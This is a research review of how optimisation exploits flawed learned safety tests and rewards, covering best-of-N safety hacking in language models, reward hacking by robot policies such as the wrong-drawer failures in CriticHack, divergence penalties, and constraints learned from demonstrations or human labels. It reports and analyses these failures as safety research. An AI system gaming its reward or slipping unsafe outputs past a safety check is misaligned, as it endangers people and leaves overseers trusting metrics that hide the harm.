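Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a way of searching for reward that is simpler than training. A fixed policy generates N candidates independently, a learned safety test rejects some, and a learned reward function picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate. They worked out how likely this search is to select a false acceptance, which is an unsafe candidate that passes the test. The paper is mainly about language models, for which a candidate is an answer to a prompt.

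Of the candidates the test accepts, set A contains the safe ones and set B the unsafe ones. Safety hacking occurs when the procedure returns a member of B. Wachi and colleagues divide the failure into contamination, the presence of B among the accepted candidates, and amplification, the extra probability of choosing from B caused by ranking by reward.

Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single candidate belongs to A and scores above t, and define Ψ_B(t) in the same way for B. If no member of A scores above t and at least one member of B does, the procedure must return an unsafe candidate. So for every t,

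P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N.

The first term is the probability that none of the N candidates is both safe and above t. The second term removes the cases in which no unsafe candidate is above t either. Swapping A and B gives the probability of an event in which the choice must be safe, and subtracting that from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe choice.

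In the simplest case, t is the highest score that any safe accepted candidate can reach, so Ψ_A(t) is zero. If each candidate has a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, accepted and above that score, the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N. This is 0.01 for one candidate, about 0.10 for ten, 0.63 for 100 and 0.99 for 500. The safety test is no worse at larger N, but the search has more chances to find an unsafe candidate that passes the test and outscores every safe accepted one.

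Unsafe candidates don't need to outscore every safe one for this to happen. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking tends to 1 if there is some threshold t_N, which may rise with N, such that

N · Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N · Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞.

N · Ψ_A(t_N) is the expected number of safe accepted candidates above the threshold. The condition therefore means that, as the search grows, unsafe candidates replace safe ones at the very top of the ranking. It holds if errors in the learned reward follow a bell curve, true rewards vary only within a finite range, and the errors are more widely spread among unsafe candidates than among safe ones. The rarity of unsafe candidates affects only how large the search must be before they dominate the top.

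A low average error gives little protection. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two outcomes, in which the unsafe one has probability ε and a slightly higher learned reward. As ε shrinks, the average errors of both the safety test and the reward shrink too. Yet with about (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) candidates, safety hacking happens with probability 1 − δ. If ε is one in a thousand, about 3,000 candidates give a 95% chance of an unsafe choice. A report that a safety test is 99.9% accurate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many candidates the optimiser will consider.

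### Testing the tail condition

Wachi and colleagues first tested this in a toy problem where they knew which candidates were safe. A candidate was safe and accepted with probability 0.39, unsafe and accepted with probability 0.01, and correctly rejected otherwise. Among accepted candidates, safe ones had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The learned reward was the true reward plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe candidates and 1.0 for the unsafe ones.

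With one candidate, the procedure returned an unsafe choice in 2.3% of the cases where it returned anything. With 8,192 candidates, the rate was 99.96%, and the average true reward of the choice fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates kept the rate near its starting level, so having more unsafe candidates did not by itself cause the increase. When both groups had the same small errors, a larger search was safer, and the rate fell to zero by 32 candidates.

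The experiment with language models gave a less dramatic result. The procedure chose among up to 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. Nobody had a perfect measure of safety, so a separate classifier's labels served as the standard for which answers were really unsafe. With one reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% for a single answer to 13.4% for 256. With a different reward model but the same answers, safety filter and classifier, it fell to 6.8%.

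At N = 256, prompts for which every accepted answer was unsafe accounted for 1.6% under both reward models. Nearly all the rest of the difference came from how often an unsafe answer outscored the best safe one, which was 11.7% with the first reward model and 5.3% with the second. So the error rate of a safety test doesn't settle how dangerous the final choice will be. The same contaminated set was a growing hazard under one reward and a shrinking one under another. (The fall is no guarantee for larger searches, because the theorem concerns scores so extreme that 256 answers may not reach them.)

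Ray and colleagues hoped that robots could reuse a cost function that penalises striking people from one task to the next. The cost function may have the same gaps in every task, but whether the robot exploits them depends on what the new task rewards. A cost function that worked for sweeping floors could fail for carrying parcels, even if its code stayed the same.

### From sampled answers to trained robots

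The proofs also apply when each candidate is a robot's whole trajectory instead of a piece of text, provided that a fixed policy generates the trajectories independently and that reward and safety are scored for each trajectory as a whole. For example, a robot would fit the theory if it simulated 500 complete routes, discarded those with too much predicted safety cost, and followed the best remaining route without replanning.

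The theory does not cover most robot learning. It excludes methods that build a trajectory step by step, such as tree search, and adaptive methods, whose later candidates depend on how earlier ones scored. Ordinary reinforcement learning is adaptive because each update makes high-scoring actions more likely in the next batch. Wachi and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that adaptive search could amplify errors more strongly because it steers towards high scores instead of finding them by chance.

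Errors in a robot's learned model of its surroundings can also cause false acceptances. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the 2022 result on reward hacking from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. In a large set of policies, there will almost always be some pair that an imperfect model ranks in the wrong order. Even with a correct cost function, the planner may choose a route because the model wrongly predicts that the people on it will move out of the way.

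*FAITH* (2026) trains a robot's task policy to earn as much reward as possible while a learned safety filter can alter each action before the robot carries it out. The reward itself contains no safety term. The paper states that the learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so its theoretical guarantee does not cover the deployed controller. If the filter lets through a dangerous action that earns high reward, the policy may well learn to take it. *FAITH* also keeps training the filter on stored experience, including earlier unsafe moments, which could close such a gap if the safety signal registers the harm. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

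The best direct evidence that adaptive training amplifies wrongly approved behaviour in robots comes from an experiment that used a reward rather than a separate cost. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates success from camera images. At the start, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward instead came from the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

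Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the completion record. The success rate improved in every case, so measuring it alone would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

Their explanation starts from what happens when training maximises a score but also penalises departure from the initial policy. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each attempt is proportional to

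old probability × e^(score/β),

where a large β means gentle optimisation. Under gentle optimisation, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Training replaced those failures with successes and wrong-drawer attempts alike. A false acceptance can therefore spread early in training without outscoring good behaviour at all. The tails that Wachi and colleagues analysed become decisive when optimisation is strong.

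Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training. In a task where the arm had to stack a particular cube, the rule flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it from 18% to zero in the other two. These results strongly support the mechanism, although the experiments covered only two tasks and used one to eight training runs per reward.

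### Staying close to a reference policy

If hard optimisation finds the gaps, one response is to optimise less. A common method is to penalise the new policy for departing from a reference policy whose behaviour people already know, such as one that imitates human operators. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version of this idea, showing that however little information a written reward carries about the true one, some such reward still allows an improvement on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

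Laidlaw and colleagues explain why staying close should help. Designers choose a measure because it matches their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. For example, in a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A policy trained on average speed alone learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in human driving was no evidence that a high average speed would still mean short journeys when the ramps were blocked.

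They define a correlated proxy as a written reward whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive in the situations the reference policy meets. They measure departure by the χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence), which for two distributions p and p_ref is

χ² = Σ p(y)² / p_ref(y) − 1.

It is zero when the two are identical and grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely does. With gains over the reference policy measured in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

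true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (written gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

If ρ is 0.8 and the written gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy has to move to χ² = 4 to get the same written gain, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The same argument limits how far an intended cost can rise when the written cost correlates with it.

In the traffic simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of about −2,280, and unrestricted training on average speed lowered it to −57,380. Training with a χ² penalty raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward. The penalty worked best when it applied to the share of time the policy spends in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy could give only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step and still leave the patient's blood glucose far outside the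 healthy range. Penalising differences between the two policies' individual actions did not prevent this.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train instead against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation. This gives a tighter bound, which guarantees a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the first example above. They also identify weaknesses in the earlier method. Its published results depended on using the true reward, which a designer would not have, to choose the penalty's strength. The network that estimated the divergence was also undertrained, so the policy still entered situations that the reference policy never visited. In those situations, which for a safety cost may be the ones nobody has examined, the true reward could be anything, so a correlation gives no protection.

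Wachi and colleagues prove a similar result for safety hacking. Let κ be the share of the reference policy's accepted candidates that are unsafe. For any policy that chooses among accepted candidates and stays within a divergence χ² of that reference,

P(unsafe choice) ≤ κ + √(χ² · κ · (1 − κ)).

The bound does not depend on N, so a larger search cannot drive the probability towards 1 as long as the divergence stays fixed. But the bound allows the largest proportional increase in probability for the rarest harms.

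| Unsafe share under the reference, κ | Highest possible share at χ² = 0.1 | Highest possible share at χ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 40% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 10.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 1.01% |

At a divergence of 1, an unsafe behaviour that starts at a rate of 10% can become at most four times as common, while one that starts at 0.01% can become about a hundred times as common. A fatal collision is more likely to start near 0.01% than near 10%.

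If χ² is zero, the unsafe share is exactly κ. Limiting departure therefore limits amplification but does not reduce contamination. In the toy problem, a penalised version of the procedure kept the rate of unsafe choices between 0.015 and 0.024 at every search size, about the same as choosing at random among accepted candidates. With a much weaker penalty, the rate rose to 0.15 at N = 8,192.

The penalty can also make the outcome worse. The second language reward model tended to rank safe answers higher, so limiting the search also limited this benefit. At N = 256, the penalised procedure chose an unsafe answer in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for plain maximisation.

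Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures, which increased with distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint. Changing the reward worked better. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer. Wrong-drawer failures then rose only from 14% to 16%, similar to the result of training on the completion record, and wrong-cube stacks fell from 20% to zero. This fix requires a simulator during training and addresses only rewards earned by moving the wrong object. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more general method, which uses feedback to correct the written reward itself. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected reward does at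 least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. For a safety constraint, this is a weak guarantee if the reference policy is unsafe.

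## Learning the cost from people

People avoid many dangers that they would never think to list, so Ray and colleagues could reply to their critics that a program can learn the cost function from people and nobody has to write it by hand. Some methods infer what people are avoiding from examples of them doing a task safely. Others use people's judgments of what a robot has done. Both replace a designer's list with assumptions about the people and the robot, and the learned cost is wrong when those assumptions are wrong.

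### Inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning starts with a known reward function and a set of demonstrations assumed to be safe. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an agent earns more reward for arriving sooner. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion is standing on it. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one. A program that compares the two choices can infer from the reward the expert gave up that something forbids the lower bridge, even if it has no information about lions.

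The method repeats two steps. First, it trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, which at the start forbids nothing. Then it compares that policy with the demonstrations and forbids places that the policy visits but the experts never did. In a grid example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the first policy heads straight for the goal, and the method forbids part of that path. The next policy finds another shortcut, which the method also forbids, and this continues until the policy follows the experts' route.

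Anwar and colleagues extended this from grids to robots with continuous movements by using a neural network, ζ(s,a), whose output is near 1 if an action is permitted in a state and near 0 if it is forbidden. The learned cost is 1 − ζ. They assume that an expert picks a permitted trajectory τ with probability proportional to e^(β·r(τ)), where r(τ) is its total reward and a larger β means a more nearly perfect expert. Training adjusts ζ to maximise

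average over demonstrations of [β·r(τ) + log ζ(τ)] − log Z,

where ζ(τ) is the product of ζ over the steps of the trajectory, and Z is the sum of e^(β·r(τ))·ζ(τ) over all possible trajectories. The first part rises when the network permits what the experts did. The second part, −log Z, rises when the network forbids other trajectories, and the high-reward ones matter most. On its own, this formula would favour forbidding everything except the demonstrations, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that rewards the network for permitting as much as it can.

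In one test, an agent was meant to drive laps around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile. An agent trained on the reward alone moved on and off a single golden tile and earned more points than the expert. With a constraint learned from the expert's laps, the agent matched the expert on the intended task. The best argument for learning constraints this way is that nobody had to anticipate the trick.

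The method treats whatever the demonstrators do as permitted. If warehouse couriers habitually walk under a raised forklift, the robot will learn that this is allowed. The training data also contain no evidence about dangers that neither the demonstrators nor the training policy came near.

### A wrong reward gives a wrong constraint

The program judges whether an expert gave something up using only the assumed reward. Suppose two corridors lead to an office, and the reward for a delivery is 100 minus the number of seconds it takes. The east corridor takes 50 seconds and the west corridor takes 60. Couriers always use the west corridor because they collect the post there on the way. The assumed reward leaves out the post, so the program calculates that the couriers gave up 10 points on every trip, and it forbids the east corridor. This constraint protects nobody, and it will keep the robot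 out of the east corridor even if it is ever needed there.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the program undervalues the loading bay, as in the earlier warehouse example, it may learn no constraint. That error can stay hidden for a long time because a robot trained on the same wrong reward also prefers the aisle, so it behaves safely. The robot would become less safe if somebody corrected the bay's reward or reused the learned constraint for a task in which the bay is attractive.

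Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, point out that most of these methods require a task reward, which demonstrations do not explicitly contain. Their method learns one overall reward from the demonstrations, then splits it into a task reward that explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible and a remainder that it treats as the constraint. They used 32 demonstrations to teach a simulated robot to carry an object on a tray without tilting the object by more than 15 degrees, then tested it with other objects and positions. Across their simulated tasks, the method's success rate in new situations was up to 72% higher than the next best method's. It also worked on a real robot arm.

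But a program can split one reward into two parts in infinitely many ways, so Jang and colleagues had to restrict the task reward. For the tray, they let it depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal. The designer no longer has to know the task reward, but still has to know what it depends on. If a designer forgot to include the post in the corridor example, the program would still attribute the couriers' detour to a constraint.

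### What behaviour can reveal

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem, learning the reward when the constraints are known. They show that a constraint can hide information about what the expert wants. In their simplest example, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions and may take the second at most 75% of the time. The second action has a reward 2 higher than the first. The expert's choices are partly random, and it would take the second action 88% of the time without the constraint, but takes it exactly 75% of the time with the constraint.

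An expert with no limit would also choose the second action 75% of the time if its reward were only ln 3 (about 1.10) higher than the first's. Under the limit, every difference of 1.10 or more leads to the same behaviour, so an observer can never tell whether the expert's reward for the second action is 2 higher or 50 higher.

The same arithmetic applies when the reward is known and the constraint is not. Suppose an observer knows that the second action's reward is 2 higher and sees the expert choose it 75% of the time. A 75% limit on how often the expert may choose that action would explain this. So would a fixed penalty of 0.90 with no limit, which would lower the difference to 2 − 0.90 = 1.10. If a new task raised the reward difference to 5, the expert would still choose the second action 75% of the time under the limit, but about 98% of the time under the penalty. If the limit is the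 true constraint, a robot that had learned the penalty would look correct on the old task but break the limit on the new one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under their assumptions, a learned reward reliably produces the right behaviour in slightly different surroundings and under any limit only if it equals the expert's reward plus a constant. If the program may consider every possible reward function, demonstrations in a world with more than one state never pin it down that far. One reason is potential shaping. If someone assigns a number η(s) to every state and adds

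η(s) − γ · E[η(s′)]

to the reward, where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, the best policy stays the same. An active limit adds a second ambiguity, since adding a multiple of the cost to the reward may not change the behaviour either.

A designer can remove both ambiguities by allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features. If the columns of a matrix Φ are the features, and the columns of Ξ are the possible shaping terms and the safety costs, a sufficient condition is

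rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

The condition is that no nonzero allowed reward can be a combination of shaping terms and costs. A computer can easily check this if the transition probabilities are known. The condition fails, for example, if speed is both a reward feature and the safety cost. So the designer's choice of features must separate "do"s from "don't"s before a program can recover that separation from behaviour.

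### Labelling what the robot did

Asking people to judge a robot's behaviour avoids having to guess what a demonstrator wanted. It also works when people cannot demonstrate the task, perhaps because the robot's body is too different from theirs. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator watches a trajectory and labels each segment safe or unsafe. A segment counts as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

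Longer segments mean less work for the evaluator, but the program then has to work out which moment was the dangerous one. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. For a segment of 1,000 steps, this product is nearly zero even if each step is 99% likely to be safe, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its whole segment. The best estimate of the probability that a state and action are safe is then

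p = g / (g + b),

where g is how often the pair appears in segments labelled safe and b is how often it appears in segments labelled unsafe. The learned cost is 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot passes through a doorway near some stairs 100 times, and 60 of those visits are in segments in which it later falls down the stairs. The doorway gets an estimate of 0.4 and therefore a cost of 1, although standing in it is harmless. The fall itself appears only in unsafe segments, so its estimate is 0 and it also gets a cost of 1. The method can label safe states as unsafe but not the reverse. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, so any policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost.

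This guarantee assumes that the labels are right, that the feedback covers every state, and that training finds the best estimate. It can still hold if the labels contain random mistakes. If evaluators miss 20% of falls, a fall gets an estimate of about 0.2, which is still below one half. But if they watch through a front-facing camera and miss 70% of the collisions behind the robot, those collisions get an estimate of 0.7 and a learned cost of zero. Training then misses the same failures that people miss, as it did with the claw that hid its failure from the camera.

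Evaluators also can't watch everything a robot does in training. Chirra and colleagues ask for labels only when a trajectory contains enough states unlike those already reviewed. This method required about 1,950 queries in one comparison and worked better than choosing trajectories at random. But it relies on a rule for deciding which states are alike, so evaluators may never see a dangerous state that the rule groups with familiar ones.

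In the experiments, a script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels. On the task where the Point robot must reach goals under a cost limit of 40, it finished with an average cost of 35.1 and a return of 24.7. The best run using the true cost had a cost of 34.2 and a return of 26.2. However, on this task and several others, the script labelled each step individually, because the obstacles were small and the robot touched them only briefly. On the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, and the program would have learned nothing. Labelling whole segments saves the most work, but it was impractical for the tasks that most resemble a real robot among obstacles.

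A designer can compensate for the excess caution by raising the limit, which improved performance on one task. But the guarantee no longer holds if the limit is raised by more than the bias, and the designer doesn't know how large the bias is.

### Choosing between two trajectories

People may find it easier to say which of two trajectories was safer than to label either. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which

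P(people prefer trajectory 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(C_1 − C_2)),

where C_1 and C_2 are the learned total costs. Training adjusts the cost function until these probabilities match people's choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* identifies a problem with using this model for safety. Choices reveal which trajectory is worse, but a limit on average cost also depends on how much worse it is.

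Suppose the true limit is 20, and a robot makes three trips with a true cost of 15 each and one with a true cost of 60. The average is 26.25, so the policy is unsafe. People also label each trip as within the limit or over it, and the program sets the learned limit to zero. It might give each ordinary trip a learned cost of −1 and the bad trip 2.5. These values put every trip on the correct side of zero and predict people's choices with 97% confidence, but they average −0.125, so the unsafe policy meets the learned limit. True costs often have a long tail, since one collision tends to lead to others, and the standard model tends to shrink that tail.

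The proposed remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. Training pushes the learned cost of an unsafe trajectory above some number δ instead of just above zero. If this raises the cost of the bad trip from 2.5 to 3.5, the average becomes 0.125 and the robot correctly fails. The table gives the true average cost of robots trained in Safety-Gymnasium with different sources of cost. The segment labels use the method of Chirra and colleagues.

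| Task and limit | Known cost | Standard preference model | Preferences with dead zone | Segment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 8.20 |
| Push, 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 20.05 |
| Button, 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 4.26 |

The standard model exceeded the limit on all three tasks, while segment labels made the robots far too cautious. On the button task, the robot trained on segment labels had a return of −2.01, compared with 8.96 for the robot trained on the known cost. Chirra and colleagues got much better results on the goal task, but they used a looser limit and had a label for every step.

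The dead zone does not recover the missing information. If the bad trip had cost 600 instead of 60, people would have made the same choices and given the same labels. A δ that suits one case is wrong for the other, and in the experiments a δ of 2 made the robots overcautious where a δ of 1 worked well. The program adjusts δ during training so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share, but that share doesn't depend on how bad the unsafe trajectories were. The method also assumes that people never make mistakes or contradict themselves.

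### Learning where failure is inevitable

Whole-segment labels can give a cost to harmless states shortly before an accident. Demonstrations have a similar effect for a different reason, even if the demonstrators are perfect and the reward is correct. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the accident has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the accident is inevitable, such as a car too close to the tree and going too fast to stop or swerve. The tube includes the failure set and is usually larger.

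In the first proof, an expert who never has an accident can never enter the tube, because an accident would then be unavoidable. Anyone who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set. An expert told to avoid trees therefore has exactly the same best policies as one told to avoid the whole tube, so safe demonstrations cannot show which instruction the expert was following.

The second proof shows which set the learning method recovers. In an idealised version, the learned cost of a state is

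ĉ(s) = log( learner's share of time in s / expert's share of time in s ).

In the first round, the learner has no constraint and acts with some randomness, so it visits every state. The expert never enters the tube, so the learned cost there is infinite. If the expert also acts randomly enough to visit every safe state, the cost is finite outside the tube. The method therefore forbids the tube, not the failure set. Demonstrations from many tasks can replace the expert's randomness if together they cover the safe states.

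Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it around. One version of the car could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. They used about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and separately calculated each car's true tube. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from each car's demonstrations resembled that car's tube. The learned constraints had some errors, which they attributed to gaps in the demonstrations. They think earlier researchers missed the distinction because those researchers mostly used agile robots, whose tubes are hardly larger than the obstacles.

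Suppose a light robot and a heavy robot are driving straight towards a wall. The light one can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the heavy one at only 1. A robot with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop.

| Speed | Light robot's stopping distance | Heavy robot's stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.125 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.125 m | 4.5 m |

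Both robots have the same failure set, hitting the wall. But a constraint learned from the heavy robot forbids being closer than 2 metres when moving at 2 metres per second, while one learned from the light robot allows distances down to half a metre at that speed. If the light robot uses the heavy robot's constraint, it will be safe but slow, and some jobs may become impossible.

In the reverse case, the heavy robot is trained with the light robot's constraint. At 2 metres per second and 1 metre from the wall, the heavy robot is certain to crash, but the constraint assigns no cost to this state. Qadri and colleagues show that, in theory, the robot can still learn to be safe. If training enforces a cost of exactly zero over the whole trajectory, the robot must also avoid every state that leads to a forbidden one, and even if it braked hard from 1 metre, it would enter the forbidden zone.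 With these numbers, it would learn to keep exactly its own stopping distance. In other systems, it might become more cautious than necessary.

This reassurance depends on training that looks ahead and on a limit of zero. If an engineer instead used the light robot's constraint as an alarm that triggers the brakes, the heavy robot would start braking half a metre from the wall and hit it at about 1.7 metres per second. A looser limit is also dangerous. The heavy robot would spend about 0.27 seconds in the forbidden zone before impact, or 13 steps at 50 decisions a second. If the crash ended the episode, the robot could crash every time and stay under a limit of 25.

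Learning the tube helps the robot that supplied the demonstrations. The tube marks the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, so the cost begins before the collision. Qadri and colleagues also expect that learning the tube would reduce the number of trials needed to find a safe policy.

### Whether learned "don't"s transfer

Ray and colleagues conjectured that prohibitions would carry over between tasks more easily than goals. Anwar and colleagues provided early evidence for this. They learned a constraint from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that was not allowed to go more than 3 units backwards, and reused it for an Ant with two disabled legs and for a Point robot with a different task, moving in a large circle. Both robots performed as well as experts. Constraints from two simpler learning methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the robots earned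 less reward than ones that ignored the constraint.

Chirra and colleagues later transferred a cost learned with Point to the four-legged Doggo. On the goal task, Doggo's average cost was 37.3 with the transferred cost and 40.9 with the true one, against a limit of 40. But its return was only 1.2 with the transferred cost and 1.45 with the true one, compared with about 25 for Point. Doggo barely did the task in either case, so this was not a demanding test of the transferred cost.

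Neither experiment contradicts Qadri and colleagues. For the transfer to Point, Anwar and colleagues relearned the constraint from Ant's horizontal position alone, because Point has no counterpart to the rest of Ant's state. Chirra and colleagues likewise left the robot's own velocity and acceleration out of the learned cost. A constraint that depends only on position cannot include a stopping distance, since that depends on speed. It can mark an area as off limits, and any robot that can stop in time can use it, but it cannot limit how fast a robot approaches people. A robot working near people would need that kind of rule.

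Qadri and colleagues suggest another way to make constraints transfer, but have not yet tested it. A program could learn a separate constraint from each of several robots and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. In the wall example, this would remove the heavy robot's extra margin and keep the light robot's half metre. But if one robot's demonstrations failed to reveal a danger, the combined constraint would omit it, even if the other robots' demonstrations showed it clearly.

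Transfer also matters less if the method cannot keep the original robot safe. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded people steering Safety-Gymnasium robots by keyboard. They collected 40 demonstrations per task, none of which incurred any safety cost, and then compared several learning methods on the same robots and tasks. In a task where Car pushes a box among obstacles, a robot trained without constraints had an average cost of about 245. Two configurations of Anwar and colleagues' method reduced this by only 27% and 17%. On Point's goal task, one configuration ended with a cost of 62.6, slightly more than the 61.0 of the corresponding unconstrained algorithm.

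Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method discourages the robot from entering states that look unlike the demonstrations by lowering the value of those states, rather than by inferring a constraint. This cut the cost of the pushing task to 57, but the robot's return was slightly negative, so it was not doing the task. The methods did better when the danger was simple. On a task with only a boundary to respect, another inverse constraint method reduced the average cost from 392 to about 5 and earned slightly more reward than the human demonstrators. Each result comes from only three training runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

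Inverse constraint learning infers prohibitions by looking for behaviour that scores higher than the demonstrators' did, and the human scores suggest that this is one reason for the poor results. On the pushing task, people scored an average of 7.5 with no safety cost, while the unconstrained robot scored 1.5. The robot had not found a higher-scoring shortcut that people were avoiding, so the method had little evidence from which to infer a prohibition. On the goal task, people scored 11.4 and the unconstrained robot scored 27.5. Some of that difference must come from avoiding hazards, but some may come from the difficulty of steering with a keyboard, and the method cannot separate the two.

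## Safety costs in robots built on large pretrained models

The robots described so far each learned one task or a few related ones. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "find a bed", and outputs the robot's movements. Developers usually start from a large model pretrained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The same robot may then have to fetch, stack and pour in homes its developers have never seen, so they cannot write its safety cost for just one room or one job.

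### Five hand-written checks

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained training to a large pretrained model. The simulated household robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both in turn. Its safety cost came from five safety predicates, hand-written tests that return 1 when something unsafe has happened and 0 otherwise.

- Corner: the robot collides with something in a confined space. The code compares how many nearby points on the map the robot can and cannot reach.
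- Blind spot: the robot collides with an object that it saw earlier but that is now out of view.
- Fragile collection: the robot touches and disturbs something in a dense group of movable objects.
- Critical point: an unstable object shifts or falls because of something the robot does. The simulator finds unstable objects by giving each one a push of 0.2 newtons.
- Dangerous equipment: the robot touches and disturbs an item on a list that includes gas, handsaws and grenades.

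Each violation of any of the five kinds adds 1 to a single total cost. When a predicate describes a sequence of events, the cost applies to the last step of the sequence.

A robot learns little from a cost it seldom incurs, so Zhang and colleagues tried to provoke unsafe behaviour. They drew on 150,000 simulated homes and 800,000 object models, and looked for cramped corners, crowded surfaces and precariously placed objects. When they kept the same cost function and algorithm but trained the robot in simple one-room homes without these features, its average cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

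Zhang and colleagues used the Lagrangian method for training and set the cost limit at 20% of the level where the cost had settled for a robot trained only for task success. The table gives the average cost per episode, with success rates in brackets, for three robots that started from the same pretrained model.

| Task | Trained for success only | Fixed penalty for cost | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
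| Find an object | 12.36 (82.2%) | 4.76 (75.0%) | 1.85 (86.5%) |
| Pick up an object | 7.08 (91.2%) | 7.50 (91.8%) | 0.37 (92.8%) |
| Find it and pick it up | 43.36 (60.5%) | 18.19 (45.0%) | 8.08 (63.7%) |

SafeVLA's total safety cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than that of the robot trained only for success, and SafeVLA succeeded slightly more often. Its cost was also lower on a set of tasks that every robot failed, averaging 2.20 compared with 71.68 for the robot trained only for success.

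The limit is harder to defend, because it depends on how badly the earlier robot behaved. The 20% rule gives a limit of about 2.3 for finding an object and about 8.7 for finding it and picking it up. The rule therefore allows nearly four times as many violations in the second task, although nobody judged the extra ones acceptable.

*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training leaves nothing to enforce the safety boundary once the robot is deployed, and proposes a separate layer to enforce it. This layer could reduce optimisation errors, but it would still need a correct boundary.

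### What the five checks leave out

The tests took place in homes that the robot had not seen in training, but they used the same five predicates, so they could not detect a hazard that the predicates omit. Read literally, the published pseudocode gives zero cost to a collision in which the robot drives across an open room into a person standing in plain view. None of the predicates applies, because the space isn't confined and the person isn't out of sight, part of a dense group of objects, unstable under a push of 0.2 newtons, or on the list of dangerous equipment.

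None of the five predicates mentions people, animals or spilled liquids, and none measures severity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that breaking glassware in a laboratory can be much worse than dropping a cup at home.

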